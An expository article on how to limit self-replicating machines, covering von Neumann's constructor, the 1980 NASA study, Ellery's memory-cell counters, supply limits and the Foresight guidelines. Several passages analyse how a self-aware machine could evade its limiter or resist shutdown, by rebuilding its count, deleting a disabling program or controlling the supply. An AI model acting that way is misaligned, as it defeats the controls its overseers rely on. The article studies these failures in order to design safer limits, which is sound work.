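# Limiting the replication of self-aware, self-replicating machines

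## Self-replicating machines and the limits one could set on them

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, is a machine or program that makes working copies of itself, which can then make copies of their own. Bacteria replicate this way. No engineer has yet built a factory or spacecraft that does so from raw rock and sunlight, but the idea has a long history in mathematics and space engineering because replicators multiply exponentially. One machine landed on the Moon could become an industry within decades. The same growth makes replicators dangerous, because if they never stopped copying, they would use up material and energy that their makers or others nearby might want. Many of the people who proposed such machines therefore also looked for a limiter, which is any part, rule or goal meant to restrict replication.

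It is harder to say whether a limiter can last when the machine is self-aware. A machine is self-aware in the functional sense if it has an accurate model of itself, including its limits, and uses that model in planning. This does not imply that it is conscious. Such a machine could work out what its limiter does, and then maintain it, work around it or remove it.

### Von Neumann's constructor

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of machine replication in the late 1940s. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the early work on self-reproducing machines, describes his design, which has a builder, a copier, a controller and a tape. The design overcame an old objection to self-replication. A machine that copies itself seems to need a description of itself, but that description is part of the machine, so it must contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

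The builder can read a description of any machine from a tape and construct that machine. The copier can duplicate any tape, and the controller runs the other two in the right order. Together they can replicate when the tape describes the builder, copier and controller. The controller first starts the builder, which reads the tape as instructions and assembles a second builder, copier and controller. This new body has no tape yet, so the controller starts the copier, which duplicates the tape symbol by symbol without interpreting it. The duplicate goes into the new body, and the parent switches on its offspring, which is now a complete replicator too. Because the tape is used both as instructions and as data to copy, it has to describe only the body, not itself.

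Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a NASA summer study, describe von Neumann's first, more mechanical model of a self-replicating machine. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks one up, tests whether it is the part specified on its tape, and either joins it to the others or throws it back, all "without really understanding what it is doing". Von Neumann later moved to a grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states, because he could treat that version rigorously. *From Idea to Reality* points out that his design includes neither fuel nor self-repair. The design also assumes a supply of parts, so it does not address the problem of closure (the extent to which a replicator can make its own parts from what it finds around it).

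Von Neumann wanted his machines to evolve, which is possible because each machine both follows its tape as instructions and copies it for its offspring. If a symbol on the tape changes, the builder makes a different body and the copier writes the change onto the offspring's tape. Von Neumann saw this as a route to machines more capable than their parents, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to keep a limiter in place, because changes to the limiter can be inherited too.

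The architecture leaves three places for a limiter. The first is the description on the tape, which can include an instruction to stop after a set number of copies. Every offspring then receives the limiter automatically, but one copying error can delete it from a machine and all its descendants. The second is the body, where the limiter can be a lock on the builder or a missing component. The builder makes only what the tape describes, so a lock that engineers fit by hand to the first machine and leave off the tape is missing from the first copy. A lock that the tape does describe is inherited, but it is as exposed to copying errors as the rest of the description. The third is outside the machine, where someone can cut the power, stop a supply or take machines apart. The copier never touches an outside limiter, so it does not mutate along with the machines, but it has to reach every one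 of them.

### Rate, generations and population

Limiting replication may mean limiting the replication rate (how many copies a machine makes per unit of time), the number of generations, or the total population. A limit on one does not necessarily limit the others.

Suppose that in each round of copying every machine makes r offspring, and that parents go on copying in later rounds. Each machine then becomes 1 + r machines per round, and after g rounds a single ancestor has grown into

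N = (1 + r)^g

machines. With r = 2 the count runs 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 243, and passes 59,000 at the tenth round. The formula assumes that nothing breaks and that materials never run short, so it describes what a limiter has to work against and not what any real population would do for long.

"Generation" can also mean a machine's distance in copyings from the first machine, and the two meanings differ when parents go on copying. After g rounds, the number of machines at distance k is C(g, k) × r^k. C(g, k) counts the ways to choose which k of the g rounds were copying steps in a machine's line of descent, and r^k counts the ways to choose one of r siblings at each of those steps. For r = 2, after three rounds there are 1 original, 6 machines at distance one, 12 at distance two and 8 at distance three, 27 in all. The table compares unlimited growth with a lower rate, with a rule that machines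 at distance two never copy, and with a population cap of 100.

| Rounds | No limit, r = 2 | Rate cut to r = 1 | No copying at distance two | Cap of 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| 5 | 243 | 32 | 51 | 100 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 201 | 100 |

A lower rate only delays growth. At r = 1, the population reaches the same 59,049 in the sixteenth round. The generation limit slows growth much more, from exponential to 1 + 2g², but the population still grows without end because the original and its direct offspring keep copying themselves. A fixed total also requires a limit on how many offspring each machine may have in its lifetime. If that limit is two, and machines at distance two from the original may not copy themselves, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 machines.

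Most people ultimately want a direct cap on the population, but a machine can respect one only if it knows how many others exist or its makers have fixed the size of the family in advance. It can obey a limit on its replication rate or on its own number of copies without that knowledge.

### The 1980 NASA study

Engineers first took up the problem in some detail at a NASA summer study in Santa Clara, California, from June to August 1980. Freitas and Merkle (2004) report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the study's leaders had informally decided to avoid fully self-replicating systems as too controversial. In the third week, NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, joined the discussions and insisted that someone address them, and four participants broke away to form their own team. The appeal of such systems was economic. An earlier NASA working group had estimated that 100 tons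 of ordinary machinery on the Moon would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, while 100 tons of replicating machinery would need less than 20. NASA's next leadership chose not to fund the plan.

The team's lunar factory was to weigh 100 tons at the start and reproduce its own mass in a year. If the factories doubled unchecked every year for sixty years, together they would be heavier than the Moon. A lack of usable ore and room would stop them long before that, though no one would choose to limit them that way.

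Freitas and Gilbreath's volume has a short passage on population control, with proposals for all three places where a limiter can go. In the machine's description, the team would put a cutoff command that counts replicas and generations as the factory completes them and stops the process at the last one. This limits both numbers, as a finite family requires. Outside the machine, a radio signal from Earth could cut the main power line of one factory or all of them. The team thought this comparatively easy because a factory makes its energy in one place and distributes it, whereas an animal makes energy in every cell. In the body, a manufacturer could leave out some vital process or piece of software and sell an infertile "mule" factory. The team expected a black market in kits that restored fertility, a problem with customers that no property of the machine itself would solve.

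They worried more about small replicators, between about 100 and 10,000 kilograms, because their numbers might grow until direct control became almost physically impossible. Their suggested controls came from ecology: predator machines that dismantle one kind of replicator, or replicators that become infertile when crowded. They noted that a linearly growing supply of predators can contain exponentially growing prey if destruction is much faster than replication, but the predators would also need careful control. On the whole, the team thought it easier to design in a limit from the start. That seems right, although each of these ideas gets only a sentence or two and no failure analysis.

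### Fixed behaviour and planning

The cutoff command would work quite differently in two machines with the same body and tape if only one of them could plan.

Von Neumann's replicator carries a complete description of its own body but is not self-aware. The builder follows the tape one instruction at a time, and the copier duplicates the symbols without interpreting them. No part of the machine uses the description to predict what the machine will do next, or what it would do if a line were different. The machine treats a stopping rule on the tape like any other line, so it cannot search for a way around the rule or notice that the rule is missing from a damaged offspring. A limiter in such a machine fails by accident or through outside tampering.

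A machine that plans with a model of itself can represent the rule that limits its replication. It can predict that its building mechanism will lock after the tenth copy and compare that outcome with its goals. If its goals call for an eleventh copy, it will treat the lock as an obstacle, like a shortage of iron. If its goals include the limit, it will treat the lock as equipment to maintain, and it can inspect its offspring to see that they have it too. Self-awareness therefore adds a new way for a limiter to fail and a new way for it to survive, and which matters more depends on the machine's goals.

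The NASA team saw the first half of this clearly. They asked what the least sophisticated machine would be that could discover and get around a disabling mechanism inside itself, and they named four abilities that it would need:

- forming new concepts
- inspecting itself
- writing its own programs
- rebuilding its own hardware, especially if the mechanism is a physical one

The team thought that a machine lacking any one of these four probably could not prevent its own shutdown. They left open whether having all four would be enough. The list is an unproven judgement that they took from a colleague in conversation.

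Designers could not easily withhold one of the four abilities, because a factory left alone on the Moon for decades needs much the same ones to repair itself. The team also doubted that hiding the limiter would work. Designers might spread it through the whole machine or leave it out of the stored description, but Richard Laing, one of the team's four members, had already published logical designs for machines that reproduce by inspecting their own bodies, with almost no prior knowledge of their structure. The team also noted that an intelligent replicator can access its own founding program, whereas an animal's brain has no direct access to its DNA. They concluded that it was nearly impossible to guarantee that an intelligent replicator would always behave well, as with people. They added that one could teach such machines right and wrong, and that the machines would probably keep to a moral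 standard more faithfully than people do. They could not test this hope, because no such machine existed in 1980.

### The argument over absent probes

A dispute about extraterrestrials made limits on replication widely known. The physicist Frank Tipler published his argument in an astronomy journal in 1980 and shortened it for the magazine Physics Today in April 1981 (Tipler 1982, *Extraterrestrial intelligence*). He started from von Neumann's constructor, a machine "capable of making any device, given the construction materials and a construction program" (quoted in Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes*). A spacecraft carrying one could travel to a nearby star, build copies from local material and launch them at the next stars, so the senders would need to build only a few probes to reach the whole galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving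 Beyond Bracewell* (2026) gives his estimate for filling the galaxy as 300 million years, which is short beside the Earth's age of 4.5 billion. Because no such probe is here, Tipler inferred that nobody had ever sent one and that no other civilization existed to do so.

The inference assumes that a civilisation able to launch such probes would do so. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of readers' letters published in Physics Today in March 1982, the astronomer Frank Drake disputed this assumption on grounds of cost, and Tipler replied that a slow probe would cost between 3 and 30 billion dollars. Another correspondent, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, disputed it on grounds of safety. He wrote that no template guarantees perfect copying and that cosmic rays would steadily alter the machines, so they would mutate as living things do. They might compete for raw materials or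 even return to attack the planet that built them. He argued that a wise society would foresee this and, if it launched replicators at all, would keep them in its own neighbourhood, which he guessed at a few hundred parsecs (a parsec is about 3.3 light years). This limit on territory would indirectly cap the population, but Benford did not explain how it would continue to hold as the machines mutated.

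In *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983), Carl Sagan and William Newman argued, as Centauri Dreams recounts it, that unchecked probes would by now have begun to consume a huge fraction of the galaxy's raw materials, and that any civilisation capable of building them would see the danger and refrain. The absence of probes would then be evidence of prudence rather than of an empty galaxy. The argument depends heavily on the replication rate, which Sagan and Newman assumed to be far higher than Tipler did. It also requires every civilisation to be prudent, since a single exception would be enough to fill the galaxy with probes. Robert Freitas, who edited the NASA volume, replied in the same year that the lack of evidence rules out only civilisations with "rapacious, cancer-like" technology. Slower or more modest replicators could exist without our noticing.

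Both sides were mostly arguing about machines with no limiter. If a dependable one could be made, Sagan and Newman's reason for never building replicators would lose most of its force. Tipler's inference would also weaken, because a capped population might stop long before it reached the Sun, and we could learn little from its absence here about who had launched it. The space engineer Alex Ellery has since tried to supply such a limiter. In his paper *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), he judges that the debate had no clear winner. In an editorial from the same year, *The prospect of von Neumann probes*, he describes a counter modelled on the one that restricts how often human cells divide, with a routine that degrades the machine's memory once the count runs out. He adds that runaway replication calls for several layers of protection, and that engineers have yet to explore the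 others.

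## Counters that stop a line of machines

A counter is probably the simplest limiter to describe. The machine starts with a set number of copies it may make, subtracts one each time it copies itself, and stops at zero. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) developed the idea as hardware. He borrowed it from the ends of chromosomes, and most of his paper is about how the biological counter works and breaks down.

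### Telomeres and the Hayflick limit

Each chromosome in a human cell is a long thread of DNA with a telomere at each end, a stretch of several thousand DNA letters that repeats the sequence TTAGGG and carries no genes. A cell has to copy its chromosomes before it divides, but the copying enzyme needs a short starter piece to begin. When the cell removes the last starter at the end of a strand, the enzyme cannot fill the gap, so the telomeres lose between 50 and 200 letters at every division.

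Ellery puts the full length of a telomere at 10,000 to 15,000 letters and says a cell stops dividing when the telomere has shortened to 4,000 to 6,000. If a telomere starts at 10,000 letters and loses 100 at each division, the cell can divide 50 times before the telomere reaches 5,000. This is close to the limit that Leonard Hayflick found in cultured cells in the early 1960s, now called the Hayflick limit. Ellery gives the limit as 50 plus or minus 10 divisions, with 80 to 90 for cells from newborns and 20 to 30 for cells from old people. According to the review *Skin senescence*, the most common cells of the outer skin divide only 15 to 20 times.

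A cell that reaches its division limit can stay metabolically active even though it has permanently stopped dividing, according to *A Review of Telomere Attrition in Cancer and Aging*. An engineer would want a lunar factory to work the same way, so that it keeps making solar cells after it stops making factories.

When a telomere becomes short, the cell's repair machinery treats it as damaged DNA, and a protein called p53 halts division or kills the cell. The biological counter therefore depends on both the shrinking telomere and the mechanism that responds to its length, and a fault in either can disable it.

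### A tail of memory cells

Ellery's replicator keeps its description in magnetic core memory, an array of small magnetic rings that each store one bit in the direction of their magnetisation. Computers used this kind of memory from about 1955 to 1975, including the one that guided the Apollo spacecraft. It tolerates radiation well, and a lunar factory could make it from many of the same materials as its electric motors. Ellery attaches a row of blank cells to the array, one for each round of copying that he wants to allow. A round has four steps:

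1. The parent removes one cell from its own tail.
2. A separate offspring counter sets how many offspring the parent makes in this round, normally two.
3. The parent assembles blank memory for the offspring, including a tail as long as its own shortened one.
4. The parent copies its stored data into the new memory.

Suppose the first machine has a tail of three cells. After one round there are three machines, each with two cells left. After two rounds there are nine with one cell each, and after three rounds there are 27 with none, so all copying stops. Because the tails of parents and offspring shorten together, their length shows how many rounds have passed, and the original machine can make no more copies than its youngest descendant.

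When a cell divides, it becomes two daughters with shortened telomeres, and no parent remains. A machine survives its own replication, so its designer has to make sure that the parent's tail shrinks too. Ellery's more informal account in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* leaves this out. In that account, the copier skips one cell of the tail, so each copy's tail is one cell shorter than its parent's. Taken literally, that would leave the parent's tail at full length, and the parent could go on copying itself forever.

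Ellery also insists that the machine should physically remove the cell, which he considers more robust than lowering a stored number. There are good reasons to agree. In five binary digits the number 13 is 01101, and a cosmic ray that flips the first digit turns it into 29. With two offspring per round, this would raise the maximum population from 1.6 million to 69 trillion. Radiation cannot put back a missing magnetic ring, and if the removal mechanism jams once, the machine gains one extra round instead of sixteen. A faulty program with access to the memory could overwrite a number, but it would need tools and parts to lengthen a tail. Removing the cell first also helps. If something interrupts the machine halfway through a round, it has wasted one unit of its allowance, whereas a machine that removed the cell last might finish an offspring without counting it.

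### How many machines a tail allows

With r offspring per machine per round and a tail of g cells, the final population is (1 + r)^g, the formula for unlimited growth cut off at round g. For two offspring and 13 cells this gives 3^13 = 1,594,323 machines, which is Ellery's example for the Moon. To fill the galaxy he proposes 24 rounds and gives the result as 424 billion machines. The formula gives 3^24, or about 282 billion. His larger figure matches what one gets by adding up the populations after every round from the start to the 24th:

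3^0 + 3^1 + … + 3^24 = (3^25 − 1)/2 ≈ 424 billion

That sum counts the same machines repeatedly, because parents survive into the next round's population. It counts the original 25 times. The maximum for his design is therefore 282 billion machines. The original builds the most offspring, 48, at two in each of 24 rounds.

The numbers are much smaller if each machine makes its offspring once and then stops. Darbro and von Tiesenhausen (1983), in *Sequences Generated by Self-Replicating Systems*, worked out several such rules at NASA. If every machine makes n offspring at once and then turns to other work, only the newest generation is ever copying, and the total after k rounds is

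1 + n + n² + … + n^k = (n^(k+1) − 1)/(n − 1)

With two offspring per machine and 13 rounds, this is 2^14 − 1 = 16,383 machines, about one per cent of the number the tail allows when parents keep replicating. The difference is small at first, since Freitas and Merkle note that after two rounds there are seven machines under this rule and nine if the original makes a second pair.

| Rule | 2 rounds | 13 rounds | 24 rounds |
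|---|---|---|---|
| Two offspring once, then stop | 7 | 16,383 | 33.6 million |
| One offspring in every round | 4 | 8,192 | 16.8 million |
| Two offspring in every round | 9 | 1.6 million | 282 billion |
| Three offspring in every round | 16 | 67 million | 281 trillion |

### Limits on offspring and speed

Neither a limit on generations nor a limit on offspring is enough by itself to stop growth. If only generations are limited, the earliest machines can go on copying. Darbro and von Tiesenhausen considered machines that each make two offspring, one per time step, and then stop, with no limit on generations. The number of new machines per step follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), so production soon grows by about 62 per cent per step and continues to grow indefinitely.

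If each machine may have at most n offspring and m ancestors, the population reaches (n^(m+1) − 1)/(n − 1) after m × n time steps and stays there. With limits of two offspring and three ancestors, the population grows from 1 to 2, 4, 7, 11, 14 and finally 15. To follow this rule, each machine must track how many offspring it has made and how many ancestors it has. McCord (1983) used the same two numbers in *Population Control of Self-Replicating Systems* to calculate the mix of machines at every step.

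Darbro and von Tiesenhausen wanted these limits to keep replicas reliable as well as to control the population. They expected a machine to be more likely to produce a defective replica with each one it built, and quality to fall with each generation after the original.

Ellery's tail serves as both limits, since each round shortens the parent's tail by a cell as well as the offspring's. But this works only while the number of offspring per round stays fixed, which depends on the offspring counter. If every machine's offspring counter allowed ten offspring per round instead of two, 13 rounds would produce 34.5 trillion machines. If the counter never signalled the end of the round, the machine would never have to remove another cell, and the tail would impose no limit.

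The tail also has no effect on speed. *Self-Replicating Machines are the only means through which to spread* (Ellery, 2021), a set of lecture slides, assumes that a factory takes six months to build and so reaches 1.6 million factories in six and a half years. If a round took a week, the same tail would run out in three months at the same final number, leaving people far less time to notice a fault. To slow the machines down, a designer has to add an enforced delay, such as a period in which a new machine may not copy itself. For machines that make one offspring per cycle, Freitas and Merkle show that 20 cycles produce about a million machines if newborns start copying immediately, about 10,000 if they first wait one cycle and about 1,000 if they wait two. Because a delay only postpones growth, it can complement a counter but not replace one.

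The number of offspring a designer should allow per round also depends on build time. Ellery prefers two because they reach 1.5 million machines in 13 rounds, instead of the 20 or 21 needed with one. He estimates that this would take six and a half years, but he assumes that a factory can build two others in the time it takes to build one. Freitas and Merkle point out that if twice the mass takes twice the time, single offspring give the fastest growth. Two are faster only if the pair takes less than log₂ 3 (about 1.58) times as long to build as one. At six months per factory, 13 rounds of two would take 13 years, while 21 rounds of one would take ten and a half years and end with 2.1 million factories.

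This matters for safety because a machine that makes one offspring per round needs no offspring counter, and Ellery considers the tail reliable in that case. Unless building in pairs saves a lot of time, his design would be faster and safer without the offspring counter, which is the part that worries him most.

### Cancer and the rebuilt tail

Ellery compares a broken offspring counter with cancer, in which cells escape the Hayflick limit. Most do so with telomerase, an enzyme that adds the lost repeats back onto the telomere. The cells that produce eggs and sperm need this enzyme to keep their telomeres long, since otherwise each generation would start with shorter telomeres than the last. Nearly every other cell also carries the genes for telomerase but keeps the enzyme switched off or almost off.

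Telomerase is active in about 85 to 90 per cent of human cancers, according to *Alternative Lengthening of Telomeres*. The other 10 to 15 per cent lengthen their telomeres by copying the sequence from other telomeres. Tumours treated with drugs against telomerase can switch methods, as Ellery notes. The gene for p53 is mutated in up to half of cancers, so the detector no longer responds properly. According to the review *Telomeres and aging*, switching on the active part of telomerase is enough by itself to let human connective-tissue cells escape the count and divide indefinitely in culture. A tumour needs other changes as well, such as a blood supply.

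A constructor that builds a new tail for itself or its offspring is closer to telomerase than a stuck offspring counter is, although Ellery calls the analogy exact. With a stuck counter, the tail still shrinks normally, but the constructor makes too many machines per round. Building new tails seems the more serious danger.

In von Neumann's architecture, the builder makes whatever the tape describes. If the tape described a tail of 13 cells, every new machine would get 13, and the count would restart in each generation. The instruction must therefore be to fit a tail as long as the parent's current one. A single copying error that replaces this instruction with a fixed number removes the limit for all that machine's descendants. Error-correcting codes can make such errors much rarer, but even one uncorrected error can matter because the affected line keeps copying after all the others have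 stopped. The builder must also be able to make tail cells in order to fit them to its offspring, whereas the body keeps its equivalent, the enzyme telomerase, switched off in most cells.

A self-aware machine could get around the counter deliberately, without waiting for an error. It can work out how many rounds it has left and, if its goals call for more, make and fit an extra magnetic ring. It could also give its offspring longer tails, or build a tailless machine of another design that makes factories. Physical removal protects well against cosmic rays and faulty software, but poorly against a machine that has a whole factory to work with.

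### A program that disables the machine

Ellery proposes a further layer behind the counters, a computer virus in the machine's memory that would activate when the offspring counter begins a third circuit and attack the machine's computing system. The machine computes with analogue neural networks rather than a conventional processor. These networks are circuits whose behaviour depends on the strengths (weights) of their connections. The core memory stores the trained weights, and the machine prints its circuits from them.

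Ellery would have the virus overwrite the machine's stored weights with those of a neural network quine. A quine is a program that outputs its own code. The network version takes the position of one of its weights as input and outputs that weight's value. Engineers would train it in advance by minimising the sum of (y − w)² over all its weights, where w is the real value and y is the network's output for it. Training for this task makes a network worse at others, so Ellery expects a machine with these weights to be unable to run a factory. He decided against having the virus set every weight to zero, which would leave the printed circuits with no working connections, because thin metal whiskers sometimes grow on electronics and might bridge the gaps.

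A further layer makes sense, but this one depends too much on the parts it is supposed to back up. The virus starts on a third circuit of the offspring loop, so the machine has to count its circuits correctly to trigger it. If the offspring counter loses count and the trigger reads the same counter, the virus never starts. A separate count, such as one of finished memory arrays, would be a better trigger. The current trigger also doesn't detect a rebuilt tail, because a machine can give its offspring 13 new cells and still keep to two offspring per round.

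A copying error could also disable the virus without anyone noticing, because the virus never runs in a healthy machine and the machine would replicate just as well without it. The virus's effect on the parent is unclear. If the parent's circuits are already printed, changing the stored weights may cripple only the machines it builds afterwards. That would still end the line, though the parent could keep building useless factories.

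A planning machine could delete the virus before building a third offspring. Ellery mentions a read-only alternative to core memory in which the builder weaves the data into the wiring, so no software could delete the virus. But the machine could still leave the virus out when it weaves its next offspring's memory.

### One-way counters in chips and genes

Secure computer chips already contain counters that run in only one direction. Some have a row of tiny fuses that the chip can burn out but not restore. Makers of phones and game consoles use them to keep owners from reinstalling old software with known security holes. An important update burns a fuse, and at start-up the chip won't run software whose version number is lower than the number of burnt fuses. Other chips use a monotonic counter, a stored number that programs can read or raise but that the circuits prevent them from lowering.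 The fuses correspond to Ellery's physical tail, and the monotonic counter to a protected version of the stored number. Both rely on a check that reads the count, so an attacker who can make the chip skip the check doesn't need to reset the count.

These counters work partly because a phone cannot manufacture phones. A new chip leaves the factory with all its fuses intact, which does no harm because the owner of the old chip cannot make a new one. A replicator makes its own chips, so burnt fuses would restrain it only if it burnt the same number in every copy.

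Geneticists have designed a one-way counter that does pass from parent to offspring. An organism normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself onto the partner chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and a small release can spread through a whole species. To keep a drive local, Noble, Min and colleagues proposed splitting it into a chain in *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (2019). In a chain of three, element C causes the copying of B, and B causes the copying of A, which carries the change that people want to spread. Nothing copies C, so it passes to half the offspring like any other gene, and natural selection gradually removes it because it slightly harms its carriers. Without C, B is no longer copied and declines too, and then so does A. The loss takes many generations and is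 much less exact than a count of cells.

Noble and colleagues modelled five neighbouring populations that exchange one per cent of their members each generation. After a release in the first population, A spread to nearly every member there, reached a frequency of about 80 per cent in the second population and 20 per cent in the third, and hardly appeared in the last two. An ordinary gene drive took over all five. These results come only from simulations, and three years later Verkuijl, Anderson and colleagues were still studying the design with mathematical models in *Daisy-chain gene drives* (2022).

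A daisy chain has one clear advantage over a telomere because it has no detector to break. A telomere only marks how far the count has gone, so a cell with a broken detector can divide past the limit. In a daisy chain, the elements that do the copying run out, and *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (Esvelt and Gemmell, 2017) describes them as "genetic fuel". Ellery's blank cells also only mark the count, because the machine does not need them to build anything. A designer could make the limit harder to bypass by having each round use up a component that the builder needs to work.

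The chain can still fail if a piece of one element moves into another further down and closes the chain into a loop. Noble and colleagues call the result a "daisy necklace", which keeps itself going and spreads like an ordinary gene drive. They thought this likely enough to rule out safe use with the technology of the time. Similar stretches of DNA in the different elements created the risk, so they searched for dissimilar versions and found 15 that worked about as well as the original. They left the stability of these versions in large populations for others to test. A machine that can make all its own parts has a closed loop from the start, so a component works as fuel only if the machine has to get it from elsewhere.

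## Withholding parts, energy or instructions

A designer can limit replication by making a machine that lacks an essential part, fuel or set of assembly instructions and has to get it from a supplier, who can ration it. A counter, by contrast, leaves the machine with everything it needs to build another copy. Withholding an essential item does not rely on the machine's own software, so it is attractive for a machine that might rewrite that software.

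### Closure and the supply cap

Freitas and Merkle describe a factory as having full closure of parts if it can make every one of its components. If it cannot make one of them, someone has to supply that part or the factory cannot replicate. Closure also applies to energy and information, since a machine may need power it cannot generate or control signals it cannot produce. Engineers sometimes call the supplied items "vitamin parts". Humans similarly can reproduce but have to eat vitamin C, which most other vertebrates make for themselves.

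Suppose that each machine needs v units of something it cannot make, and that S units of it exist. The machines can then build at most

N = S/v

copies, rounded down, whatever their software does. If they depend on several such items, the smallest ratio sets the cap. If they salvage the item from broken machines, S/v limits how many copies can exist at one time, but not how many they ever build. A supplier may also deliver s units a year instead of handing over one fixed stock. The population can then grow by at most s/v machines a year, which is linear growth, and it stops soon after the deliveries do.

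*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a small spacecraft that would mine asteroids, print metal parts and assemble them with a robotic arm. It would make 47 of the 70 kilograms needed for each copy, mostly mining and printing machinery. The other 23 kilograms, including computers, sensors and solar cells, would come from Earth. Borgue and Hein round the share the spacecraft can make itself, called closure, to 70 per cent.

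Suppose engineers launch one such probe with 230 kilograms of these parts. S is 230 and v is 23, so the probe and its descendants can build at most ten more probes of this design, for a total of eleven, even if their software fails. If every probe makes one copy per round, the population runs 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 11, because the fourth round has parts for only three.

Better engineering would weaken this limit. If the probe could make 90 per cent of its own mass, each copy would need only 7 kilograms from Earth, and the same store would supply 32 copies. Whoever pays for the launches will want that improvement. Borgue and Hein estimate that their probe becomes cheaper to launch than a fleet of ordinary probes after about 17 replications at 70 per cent closure, and after four at 90 per cent.

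The last few per cent are much harder. Early studies of manufacturing in space put the attainable closure at 90 to 96 per cent, but for factories that did not have to replicate. In *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, the metallurgist Marinko (2026) points out that the remainder includes semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and wire insulation, which are among the hardest things to make. A chip plant draws on tens of thousands of specialised inputs. According to Freitas and Merkle, a machine that makes microchips may weigh about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it, so a replicator would have to copy tons of equipment to supply itself with a few ounces of chips. Chips are therefore a good part to withhold, because they are light to ship and very hard to replace.

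Withholding energy differs from withholding parts because a machine uses energy all the time. If a transmitter beams P watts to machines that need p watts each, it can keep at most P/p of them running. Turning off the transmitter stops existing machines as well as new ones. Borgue and Hein's probe couldn't be stopped this way because it runs on sunlight.

### Salt and metal on the Moon

In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), Ellery and Eiben proposed two supply limits, which they call kill switches, for the lunar factory that Ellery later fitted with a tail of memory cells. One is ordinary salt, which people on Earth would ship or refuse to ship. The other is a central depot near the Moon's south pole that would mine metals from asteroid debris.

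| Withheld supply | Source | What the factory can no longer make |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium and chlorine | Salt from Earth | Aluminium-nickel-cobalt magnets for motors, transparent glass, pressure-sensitive quartz, light sensors, silicone plastics and oils, binder for lunar soil, drilling mud, fresh electrolyte for refining metals |
| Tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium | Depot on the Moon | Ferrite magnets for motors, tool steel, magnetic and sealing alloys, cathodes for vacuum tubes, light sensors |

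Either loss would cripple the factory, since it could no longer make the motors that drive its machinery. Losing the metals would also stop it from making electronics, because Ellery and Eiben build these from vacuum tubes. Each tube has a tungsten cathode, a nickel anode and wiring made of kovar, an alloy containing nickel and cobalt.

Withholding the metals would probably limit replication more firmly than withholding salt, because the metals stay in the finished machine and every new factory needs its own supply. One of the magnetic alloys is 80 per cent nickel, and the tool steel is 9 to 18 per cent tungsten. Salt mostly supplies reagents. The factory turns it into hydrochloric acid to break down lunar minerals, and several of the later reactions give the acid back. If shipments stopped, a factory could keep running on its existing stock until leaks and products such as the binder used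 it up. It could also give half its stock to an offspring, and both would then refine metal more slowly. v therefore has no fixed value for salt, so nobody can calculate a reliable cap from the amount delivered.

Ellery and Eiben warn that central supply depots become traffic bottlenecks as the number of factories grows. If the number of factories doubles every year, a depot's deliveries must double too. Its owners could open more depots, but would then have to guard all of them. If the factories' own machines do the mining at a depot, the factories control the kill switch meant to restrain them.

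The choice of supplies is specific to the Moon. Ellery and Eiben note that the salt limit would not be possible on Mars. They also considered a stricter arrangement in which one central plant builds all the replicators and no replicator can build another. They rejected it as impractical because it gives up most of the benefit of self-replication.

### Instructions from outside

Each machine in von Neumann's design carries a full description of itself, but the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a broadcast architecture in which machines receive their instructions from a central computer instead. He meant it for molecular constructors, tiny machines that would build things by placing molecules one at a time. Freitas and Merkle explain that the computer would transmit one instruction, all the constructors would carry it out, and the computer would send the next. By the end of the sequence,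 each constructor would have built another that follows the same broadcasts, so the population would double each time the computer repeated the sequence. Once there were enough constructors, the operator would change the instructions and they would all make something else.

The constructors need no computer or stored data. In an early version, Merkle wanted them to be barely able to follow an order such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left". The constructors received these orders as sound and took their energy from a chemical fuel supplied separately, so the operator could withhold either. Freitas and Merkle compare this design with the ribosomes in a living cell, which build proteins according to messages from the nucleus. They cite an experiment in which a molecule that blocked one type of message cut production of the corresponding protein by 98 per cent.

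Broadcasting has an advantage over the shutdown signal that the NASA team proposed, which has to reach a machine to stop it. A machine that relies on broadcast instructions stops when it receives none, so a broken receiver or a jammed channel leaves it idle. Freitas and Merkle found the same principle in the rules of BattleBots, a televised contest between fighting robots. A robot had to cut power to its motors and weapons within one second of losing its control signal.

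Instructions are harder to ration than parts, however. Each chip a supplier loses gives the machines only one chip, but a machine with a memory can record an instruction sequence once, replay it indefinitely and pass it on. Freitas and Merkle estimate that the description of a self-replicating system is often shorter than a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, although a lunar factory would surely need far more. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the instructions or sending false ones. But the machine has to decode each instruction before its arm can carry it out, and if it can monitor the arm, it can record the movements.

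A constructor as simple as Merkle's cannot be self-aware, because it has nowhere to store a model of itself. People can stop it from replicating by ending the transmission, as long as they run the transmitter. If a planning machine runs it instead, the constructors are that machine's tools, and the architecture does not restrain it.

### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit organisation that promotes nanotechnology, turned several of these ideas into voluntary guidelines after a workshop in February 1999. The participants, who included Merkle, agreed that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The version published in 2000 recommends that designers make devices

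- depend completely on one artificial fuel, or on artificial "vitamins" that do not exist in nature
- need broadcast transmissions in order to replicate
- route their control signals through the whole device, so that its parts do not work separately
- stop working on a programmed date.

It also recommends encrypting blueprints and recording every replication. Freitas and Merkle report that the physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines were possibly "a bit too cautious" but noted that people could relax them later.

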